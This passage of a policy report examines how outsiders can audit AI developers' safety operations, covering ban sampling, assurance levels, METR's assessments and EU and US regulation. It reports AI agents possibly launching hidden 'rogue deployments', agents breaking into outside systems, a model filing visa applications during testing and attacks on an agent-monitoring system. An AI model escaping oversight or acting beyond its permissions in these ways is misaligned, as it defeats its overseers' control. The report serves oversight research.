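Auditors routinely check claims by banks, airlines and cloud companies about how well their staff and systems performed last year, and they rely largely on the companies' own records. If an accountant can check a bank's loans this way, an outsider should be able to check a developer's bans. This is a serious objection to the thesis that operational claims are much harder to check than capability claims. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, prospective buyers and penetration testers, who break into a system with its owner's permission.

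### Controls on one date and over a period

SOC 2 is a standard format for such checks in the technology industry. An accounting firm examines a company's controls over matters such as security, confidentiality and privacy, and writes a report that customers can ask to see. A Type I report covers only the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type II report also covers how they operated over a period, often six or twelve months.

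A developer might require staff to review every flagged account within 24 hours. If it introduced the rule on Monday, it could in principle pass a Type I examination dated Tuesday. For a Type II report covering January to June, the auditor would need evidence from all six months, including holiday weekends.

AI developers already have SOC 2 reports, but these mainly cover information security. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that outside assurance also covered the companies' organisational controls or their compliance with their own safety frameworks.

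In a SOC 2 examination, the company writes the description of the system that the auditor examines. A developer could leave out a platform that only contractors use, deliberately or by mistake, and still get a clean report on everything else.

An audit also needs a claim precise enough to test. Cotra's complaint about vague claims concerns the loss of control of AI. It applies less to bans and reviews, because a developer could already define "reviewed within 24 hours", even if nobody yet knows how to define "under control".

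### Testing six months of bans

An auditor would probably combine four kinds of test:

| Test | What the auditor does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Walkthrough | Follows one flagged conversation from the classifier to the ban, with the staff who handle each stage | Staff may take more care when an auditor is watching |
| Sampling | Picks decisions at random from the whole period and looks for the evidence behind each one | The list of decisions may be incomplete |
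| Re-performance | Gives the original conversation and the written rule to a second reviewer, who doesn't see the first verdict | Both reviewers may misjudge the same disguised request |
| Comparison with outside records | Checks the company's figures against another organisation's, such as NCMEC's count of the reports it received | Most decisions leave no trace outside the company |

Suppose the auditor picks 60 ban decisions at random and all 60 followed the rules. As with 60 failed attempts at a capability test, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%. One error among the 60 would raise that bound to about 8%.

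The size of the list hardly affects the calculation, which is why auditors can work with small samples. But Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, so even if a sample of 60 were clean, the error rate could still be close to 5%, or more than half a million wrong bans. A random sample would also contain few or no bans for biological misuse, so an auditor who cared mainly about those would need to sample them separately.

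The 5% applies only to the cases on the company's list. If 1,200 flags needed review but a software fault deleted 200 of them before they reached the queue, the company could honestly list only the other 1,000. If its staff handled all of those correctly, the auditor's 60 cases would contain no errors, even though the company had failed to review 17% of the flags.

Auditors call this the problem of completeness, and they deal with it partly by sampling in the opposite direction. Tracing bans back to conversations shows whether the bans were justified, but to find out whether violations led to bans, the auditor has to start from the conversations. For Anthropic's contractor platforms, even a list of all flags would have been the wrong place to start, because the classifiers never checked that traffic. The auditor would have needed to compare the number of requests recorded by the servers that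 run the model with the number the classifiers had checked.

With the developer's permission, the auditor can also plant cases, for example by opening 40 accounts, breaking the rules with each one and later checking whether the records include them. If all 40 are there, the records probably omit fewer than about 7% of accounts that behave in the same way.

Another method, which ecologists use to count animals, compares two lists that different people compiled separately. Say a developer has identified 900 fraudulent accounts, a payment company has identified 200 on the same service, and 150 accounts are on both lists. The developer found 150 of the payment company's 200, or 75%. If it found the same share of all fraudulent accounts, then

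total = 900 × 200 ÷ 150 = 1,200

The two lists together contain 950 different accounts, so about 250 are on neither. The estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make an account more likely to be on the other. A careful criminal would probably avoid both, so the true total would be higher.

Financial auditors can ask a company's bank whether it has the cash it reports. For most misuse of AI, the only party besides the developer with a record is the person who misused it. Financial audits can fail even when auditors can check with a bank. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion of its reported cash turned out not to exist, although its auditor had approved its accounts in earlier years.

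The comparison with other industries works well for some operational claims. An auditor with complete logs could establish how quickly staff reviewed flags, whether they followed the ban policy, and when somebody first opened a ticket about a breach. But the auditor could not determine what share of all misuse the developer catches, because no list of all misuse exists.

### Auditors on the staff

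Large companies usually have internal auditors too, who report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they examine. Gomez and colleagues, at the AI governance group Arcadia Impact, propose the same for AI developers. An internal auditor should have unrestricted access to the company's information and can examine it all year, which few outside auditors can do.

Gomez and colleagues sort that information into four kinds. Structural information includes organisation charts and safety policies, and procedural information includes the designs of controls. Operational information covers staff interviews, incident records and internal test results, and technical information covers logs, code and monitoring systems. An auditor with only structural and procedural information could check the design of the 24-hour rule but not whether anybody followed it. The auditor would also need operational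 and technical information to check whether the logs capture the relevant traffic.

Gomez and colleagues rate audits of models as the quickest to go out of date, because jailbreaks, prompting methods and the models themselves keep changing. They rate audits of the surrounding systems, such as logging, access and monitoring, as longer-lasting, and audits of governance as the longest-lasting. These ratings are a reason not to treat capability tests as the firmer kind of evidence.

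Conclusions such as "no one can make it pass" can go out of date. A score from a fixed model on a fixed test doesn't go out of date in the same way, though it may become less relevant. Gomez and colleagues include classifier reliability in model audits, so their ranking doesn't imply that findings about classifiers last. Those findings can change with a single update, as when Anthropic cut biology blocks by 85%.

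Internal auditors work for the developer, which decides whether to publish what they find, so their work helps outsiders mostly indirectly. An external auditor could repeat some of their tests, read their past warnings and ask what the company did about each one.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that can withstand deception.

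| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit covers | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely the company's own information | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer company statements | Risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
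| AAL-3 | Still fewer untested assumptions | All relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | All relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |

An AAL-1 auditor can spot a weak policy or an argument that doesn't follow from its evidence. At AAL-2, the auditor could also use interviews and internal records to find gaps between the policy and what staff do. A company trying to deceive the auditor might still succeed at any level below AAL-4.

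A developer can also mislead an auditor by honest mistake. Anthropic overlooked the contractor platforms, so an AAL-2 auditor who asked for a list of all routes to the model might have received one that omitted those platforms.

Some of the paper's contributors have an interest in its advice. Brundage leads AVERI, an AI auditing research institute that launched the same month as the paper. Other contributors work for UL Solutions, which sells testing and certification, and the AI Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI. The paper recommends more audits, accreditation for auditors and clearer insurance coverage for AI risks. These changes would create business for firms like these, though they may all be good recommendations.

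### METR's pilot at four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report is an example of assessing whole companies. From February 16 to March 16, 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and make it hard to stop.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Each also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast capabilities were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company and agreed with that company on which details could become public. It then wrote one report on all four.

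METR organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one highly robust. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

Most of the information about monitoring came from the companies, but METR had tested one company's controls more directly. Testing a control gives much better evidence about it than reading a document that describes it. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. An Anthropic employee had initiated that exercise separately, and METR used the findings in its report.

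The terms let any company withdraw silently, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. METR noted a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response. It left out some unflattering claims, contested redactions only when it had relatively strong reasons to, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It stands by its conclusions but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

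That candour makes the report easier to interpret. METR is unlikely to have concluded that "agents could start a small rogue deployment" out of politeness, which would have led it to a milder conclusion. If the report doesn't criticise a particular company, however, that is much weaker evidence that the company did well.

The pilot was also about agents acting on their own, not customers misusing a model. METR did not sample bans or measure how many harmful requests the classifiers caught, so the pilot was not an audit of those controls.

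### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. In its next one, from August to October, it studied a single company, Anthropic, in more depth to find out how much AI was speeding up research there.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but said they would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

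METR's estimates varied widely even with deep access. Its main measurement, based on an index of benchmark scores, was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted also had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. Records alone therefore could not settle the question. It should be much easier to establish from records, for example, how long staff took to review a flag.

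METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing.

METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic despite the access it receives. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought a staff survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the August report that the catastrophic risk from models available on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

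### Evaluators with desks at the company

Two arrangements that Anthropic announced in the autumn of 2026 would make such access more lasting. The first, in September, was with the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. They can observe a model's training, follow the decisions about its release and question staff. Accenture's work will include testing safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years.

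In October Anthropic began giving similar access to METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six-person team had company equipment and office space. They have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff, and Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

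The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quoted the main terms for publishing METR's reports. Anthropic cannot veto the reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms restrict Anthropic more than those for the assessment METR published three weeks later, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information.

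Anthropic has signed a separate agreement with METR, initially for eight weeks, about incidents in which a misconfiguration let Claude reach the open internet during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic says METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and that employees may share confidential information with it. Both provisions should make the investigation more complete, since an investigator limited to the known incidents could not find earlier ones. At OpenAI, METR had six days on site and had to negotiate for more transcripts.

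A team with such access could do many of the tests in a Type II audit, such as drawing its own sample of bans or reading the messages from the day of a breach. But METR's team mostly studies whether AI could escape human control, and its published work at Anthropic contains no sample of ban decisions.

The law professor Evelyn Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. According to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, other critics see a potential conflict of interest, point to past problems in the auditing industry and want stronger government regulation.

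Anthropic compares its evaluators, METR and Accenture, to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The evaluators have a similar view of the company's daily work, but Anthropic chose them itself, which a bank cannot do with its examiners.

### Secrets, users and scarce experts

Developers have good reasons not to open their records to everyone. A classifier's exact settings or a list of the disguises it misses would help an attacker. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, warns in a report that outside access can endanger trade secrets and the controls that prevent misuse.

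Attackers can target evaluators too. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its API keys in March, and in May probed its systems and tried to get internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

These risks are a reason to control how auditors see the records. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Gomez and colleagues propose clean rooms, from which nobody can take files, and limits on how much an auditor can read at once. An auditor could inspect a classifier's threshold in such a room and publish only whether it matched the company's claim.

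Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that any solution has to protect the evaluator's secrets as well as the developer's, since a developer that saw the test questions could train a model on them. Early demonstrations have been small. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that used GPT-2, an old and weak model, and five rows of data in place of a secret biosecurity test. A later project tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without letting Google see the prompts, but published its method without a score. Both projects tested models. For ban records, having a careful auditor inspect them in a locked room is probably more practical for now.

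User privacy is harder to protect, because the evidence for a ban is often a private conversation. An auditor who needs only 60 cases can read them on site with the names removed. But removing every identifying detail would also remove the evidence that two accounts belong to the same person. One solution is to replace each payment card or phone number with a code that stays the same wherever it appears. The auditor could then tell that a banned user had come back, but not who the user was.

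Because of privacy rules, Anthropic keeps most traffic from its latest models for only 30 days, so an auditor would have to sample conversations every month.

Few people can judge whether a conversation about viruses is dangerous, and fewer still can also find a flaw in a monitoring system. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told reporters that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. But the shortage of experts may be less severe for much of an audit. Gomez and colleagues think ordinary skills in auditing computer systems and security transfer well to access controls, logging and incident response. An accountant could notice that 200 flags never reached a reviewer without knowing any biology. Biologists could then spend their time on the sampled conversations that need their expertise.

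### Who pays the auditor, and who lets them in

An auditor that depends on a company's fees has a reason not to offend it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic would pay Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that it may not depend on Anthropic's fees, but it earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has an interest in customers trusting the technology.

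METR has fewer financial ties because it is funded by donations. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it is unlikely to need a developer's money soon.

Brundage and colleagues recommend several safeguards for auditors who charge fees. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and working for an AI company. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a friendly auditor. An oversight body, modelled on the one that supervises auditors of US public companies, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

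Even if someone else paid the auditor, the developer would still control the auditor's access. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, supports outside assessments that check how a developer ran its own tests and whether its conclusions follow. But as the Forum describes it, developers bring in assessors when, and in as much depth as, the developers consider most useful. A reader commented under METR's summary of its pilot that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

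METR's public disagreements with Anthropic suggest that auditors don't always give in to this pressure, but Anthropic had agreed to those reviews. In the White House accord that Anthropic signed, companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. A developer that expects findings it won't like can still try to choose a different auditor, narrow the questions or, as in METR's pilot, leave without anyone outside knowing.

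## What regulators can demand and inspect

Most outside checks on AI developers have needed the developer's permission, but a law can give a regulator the right to inspect without it. The questions that matter for each legal regime are whether the regulator can test the model, obtain records of how the company's access controls performed, and punish false statements.

As of December 2026, the European Union comes closest to having all three powers. US states mostly require developers to publish information and threaten fines for false statements, while the US federal government relies on voluntary commitments.

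### The EU's powers

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT, and requires developers of the most advanced ones to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from attackers and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. The EU has postponed its separate rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, but not these duties.

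The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has three main powers. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes them as a sequence:

1. It can demand documents and other information from a developer.
2. If these are not enough, or if the Act's scientific panel raises an alert, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through an API or other technical means, including source code.
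3. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the developer to fix the problem, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can fine a developer for refusing access or for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

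That last provision covers what a developer tells the AI Office, not the public. But if a company exaggerated its classifier's recall in a blog post, the AI Office could ask for the figure and the evidence behind it. The company would then have to correct the figure or risk a fine for repeating it.

The AI Office can request any information it needs to assess whether a developer is complying. That could plausibly include classifier test results, review times or a sample of bans, as long as they bear on serious risks. But none of the three powers lets officials enter a company's offices and search its systems, so they see what the company finds and sends. A developer that had overlooked its contractor platforms, as Anthropic did, could unintentionally leave them out of its reply.

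### The Code of Practice

Developers can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. According to Christoph, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while Meta had not signed as of May 2026. Developers that don't sign can expect more requests for information.

The Code requires independent external evaluators to test the most advanced models, with two exceptions. A developer can skip external testing if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through it, or if the developer searched for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. Few people have the necessary skills, so the second exception could apply to many models. Under the Code, evaluation teams should also get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, if one exists.

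Signatories also have deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, counted from when they learn that their model was involved:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by the lawyer Mätzler (2026). It asked developers of the most advanced models extra questions about their additional duties. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

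By October the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Euronews reporting, says the Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. The requests went well beyond capability tests, covering security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

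Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act may not cover the Hugging Face attack because its duties mainly concern models that a company puts on the European market, and most of the agents in that attack ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

The Commission calls its technical discussions with developers "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. Christoph describes the Commission unit that supervises the most advanced models as small, and cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

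### California's disclosure law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new model. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

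The law gives the state no right to test a model or to routinely inspect a developer's logs. Developers have to disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any.

SB 53 bars a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about whether it follows its own framework, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework. The attorney general could also subpoena records in an investigation, but someone first has to suspect that something is wrong.

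The wording of a framework therefore matters. If a company promises that staff will review every flagged account within 24 hours, the attorney general can compare the promise with the records. A promise of "appropriate and timely review" would be much harder to enforce. SB 53 largely leaves the wording to developers, who have a good legal reason to be vague.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But Goyal and colleagues point out that the definition is narrow, covering deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks but excluding some behaviour during evaluations. The Hugging Face attack therefore triggered no mandatory report.

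Failures of account enforcement can fall outside the definition too. OpenAI's failure to spot the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account probably would not have qualified, because the shooting did not reach the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

### Who can blow the whistle

SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers or violations, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed this group. The law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee who processes appeals against bans might not qualify, and a contractor would not.

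That omission matters because contractors do much of the work, including on the platforms where Anthropic's biological filters were off. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation, but an employee may know of a danger that breaks no law.

EU whistleblower rules cover contractors as well as employees, and have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They are less useful for frontier AI because most of the leading developers' staff work outside the EU.

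### State laws that prepare for audits

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach to SB 53 but does not take effect until January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. This deadline is shorter than California's, which is useful, but under both laws an outsider can't easily check when the company first knew of the incident.

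Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published in October 2026, reports that Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of frontier developers. SB 315 also sets rules on access to the audit results, how long to keep them and what to publish.

How much the audits reveal will depend on their scope and depth. The Illinois law is about catastrophic risk, so an auditor would have good reason to examine a biology classifier but little reason to look at bans for fraud. An annual audit could also rely mostly on company statements, as audits do at the lowest assurance level described by Brundage and colleagues.

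California and Virginia have started by addressing who can audit AI systems. Under California's SB 813, a state agency will convene groups to write standards for organisations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering audits. Under Virginia's HB 797, a legislative commission is to recommend a licensing system, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. These laws could make it harder for a developer to choose an unqualified or overly friendly auditor, but they don't require developers to hire an auditor.

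California may soon require that as well. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), released on November 18, recommends state safety standards, mandatory independent testing throughout a model's development and use, broader incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns. None of these proposals is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, had promised to work with the legislature on them from January.

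### The White House accord

The federal government has no equivalent law. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed a two-page voluntary accord. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks companies for four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in training and in service, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
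2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes problems
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three

The second and third layers concern operating effectiveness, which few outsiders have been able to examine. In that respect, the accord goes further than SB 53, but it creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

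The companies agreed on dates at a meeting on December 3. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they planned to introduce the controls, all by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

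A company could hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The accord refers to controls on models but doesn't specify whether an auditor should examine account bans or platforms that only contractors use. It also doesn't specify whether the auditor can choose its own sample of records or must accept what the company provides. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the findings, so a company could keep every commitment while the public learns only that it hired an auditor.

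### Federal reporting and testing

The government has also asked for earlier warnings. The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that the federal task force on AI is building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Its leaders warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", but their first formal meeting discussed no new laws or rules. Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, citing a State Department spokesman, that the task force's first action came after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing.

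A separate executive order from June lets developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a group led by the National Security Agency developed the framework for this access. The framework is voluntary, and Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House would not publish it. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the government tests for or what a model has to do to pass.

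The federal government can still punish some false statements under ordinary law. Knowingly giving a federal agency materially false information can be a crime, even if the company volunteered it. Securities law also bars listed companies from misleading investors, and these now include Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November. Neither rule requires a company to answer questions about its classifiers.

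The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute do much of the practical testing for their governments, by agreement with developers. They have had better access to safeguards than most outsiders, as when the UK institute tested GPT-5. But neither is a regulator, so they can report a weakness to the developer or to ministers and officials but can't fine a company for hiding one.

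The US government could use June's export controls to stop Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without any legal process for inspecting their safeguards first.

### Is disclosure enough?

The main disagreement is whether governments should inspect developers or mostly make them publish information and punish them for lying. Supporters of disclosure argue that AI changes too fast for detailed rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for this reason.

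*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies verify what they can.

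Some of the report's contributors have since joined organizations with an interest in the outcome. One of its writers is now at Anthropic, another is at the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers is at OpenAI. Even so, Singer and colleagues don't present SB 53 as sufficient. They want California to improve its ability to assess models and to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

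Others consider disclosure weak without inspection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which preceded SB 53, first set out the "trust but verify" approach to frontier AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes that report's warning that "transparency alone is insufficient" and argues that without outside verification, the state may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases.

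Some arithmetic helps here. Suppose a developer with annual turnover of $30 billion could gain $50 million by overstating a safeguard and releasing a model a month early. Counting only the fine, lying pays if

gain > chance that someone proves the lie × fine

A single fine of $1 million would not deter the company even if it were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would be $900 million, which would be enough to deter it if the chance of proving the lie were above about 5.6%. A company that lied would also risk lawsuits and lost customers, and California could charge it with several violations, so the real deterrent in both places is stronger than a single fine, though even a larger fine does little if nobody can detect the lie.

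Whistleblowers raise the chance of finding it. If five employees know that a statement is false and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

With 20 such employees it rises to 88%. These figures are only illustrative, because real employees influence each other, but they show why it matters whom the law protects.

The calculation fails when nobody at the company knows that the statement is false. Anthropic's eleven-month gap seems to have been an unnoticed mistake, so no one could have blown the whistle on it. SB 53 also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. An inspector who checked the traffic counts could have found the gap. This is the best argument for inspection, because it holds even if no one lied.

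The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise, but that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build tests that measure what assessors want them to measure. A compulsory inspection that uses a poor test could give the public more confidence than the evidence justifies. This risk is much greater when inspectors try to predict catastrophic misuse than when they count flags that nobody reviewed.

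Supporters of testing disagree about what should happen when a model fails. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compared proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. The evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release.

Disclosure with penalties should work fairly well for precise claims about things staff already know, such as the date they opened an incident ticket, provided they can safely speak up. Claims that a control covers all traffic need inspection, because the company may be wrong. Neither approach can show what share of real misuse a classifier catches.

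### The regimes compared

The table shows what each regime lets outsiders obtain.

| Regime | Capability tests | Classifier data | Records of bans and reviews | Incident records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | AI Office can demand access and run its own tests; Code requires external evaluators, with exceptions | AI Office can request them | AI Office can request them if they bear on compliance | First reports within 2 to 15 days under the Code; AI Office can request more |
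| California SB 53 | Published summaries | Only what the developer publishes, unless the state investigates | None routinely; subpoena possible in an investigation | Reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger, under a narrow definition |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published information | Only what the developer publishes, unless the state investigates | None routinely | Reports within 72 hours |
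| Illinois SB 315 | Annual auditor can review the developer's evidence | Within the audit if they bear on catastrophic risk | Within the audit if they bear on catastrophic risk | Developers must report incidents |
| White House accord | External auditor assesses the controls; access undefined | Undefined | Undefined | No duty to report; federal reporting system planned |
| US and UK government institutes | By agreement with the developer | By agreement; sometimes detailed | No right to see them | No right to see them |

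## Does verifiability favour removing a capability over guarding access to it?

A regulator that can inspect both a model and its developer's records still has to decide how much to believe about each. One argument for trusting capability removal over access controls runs as follows:

1. Outsiders should credit a safety argument in proportion to what they can check.
2. Outsiders can check that a model lacks a capability.
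3. Outsiders cannot check that access controls hold in daily service.
4. So, other things equal, a safety argument that rests on removal deserves more credit than one that rests on access controls.

This argument is a reconstruction, because each of its defenders argues for only part of it. Seth and Sankarapu come close to the first premise when they object to relying on claims that no independent party can reproducibly check. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) write in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that restricting what a model can do "grants stronger assurances against jailbreaks and misuse" than classifiers or trained behaviour. Their claim is about how well removal resists attack, which it could do even if outsiders were unable to confirm it.

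Wybitul (2025), who argues for access controls in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, accepts that giving unverified users a separate model is more robust, because the forbidden knowledge is "physically absent" from it, but considers maintaining dozens of models impractical. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats a model's lack of dangerous capabilities as a core argument that stronger safeguards aren't needed.

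### Should belief follow what outsiders can check?

The claim that outsiders can check may concern the smaller risk. Suppose misuse of an unprotected model would cause an expected $100 million of harm a year, $5 million of it involving one family of viruses. The developer proves that it has removed all useful knowledge of those viruses. It also asserts that its classifiers prevent 80% of the other $95 million. A sceptical outsider gives the assertion a 10% chance of being true and assumes that the classifiers otherwise prevent nothing:

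- expected reduction from removal = $5 million
- expected reduction from classifiers = 0.1 × 0.8 × $95 million = $7.6 million

The claim in which the outsider has little confidence still accounts for more of the expected benefit. Brundage and colleagues warn against a related mistake they call an abstraction error, which is judging one component in isolation and applying the result to the whole system or company.

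Rewarding checkable claims could also distort what developers do. Seth and Sankarapu describe an "incentive gradient" in which the rush to release products, competition between countries and the convenience of simple tests all favour quick measurements over deeper ones. Regulators would add to that pressure if they gave most credit to whatever was easiest to test.

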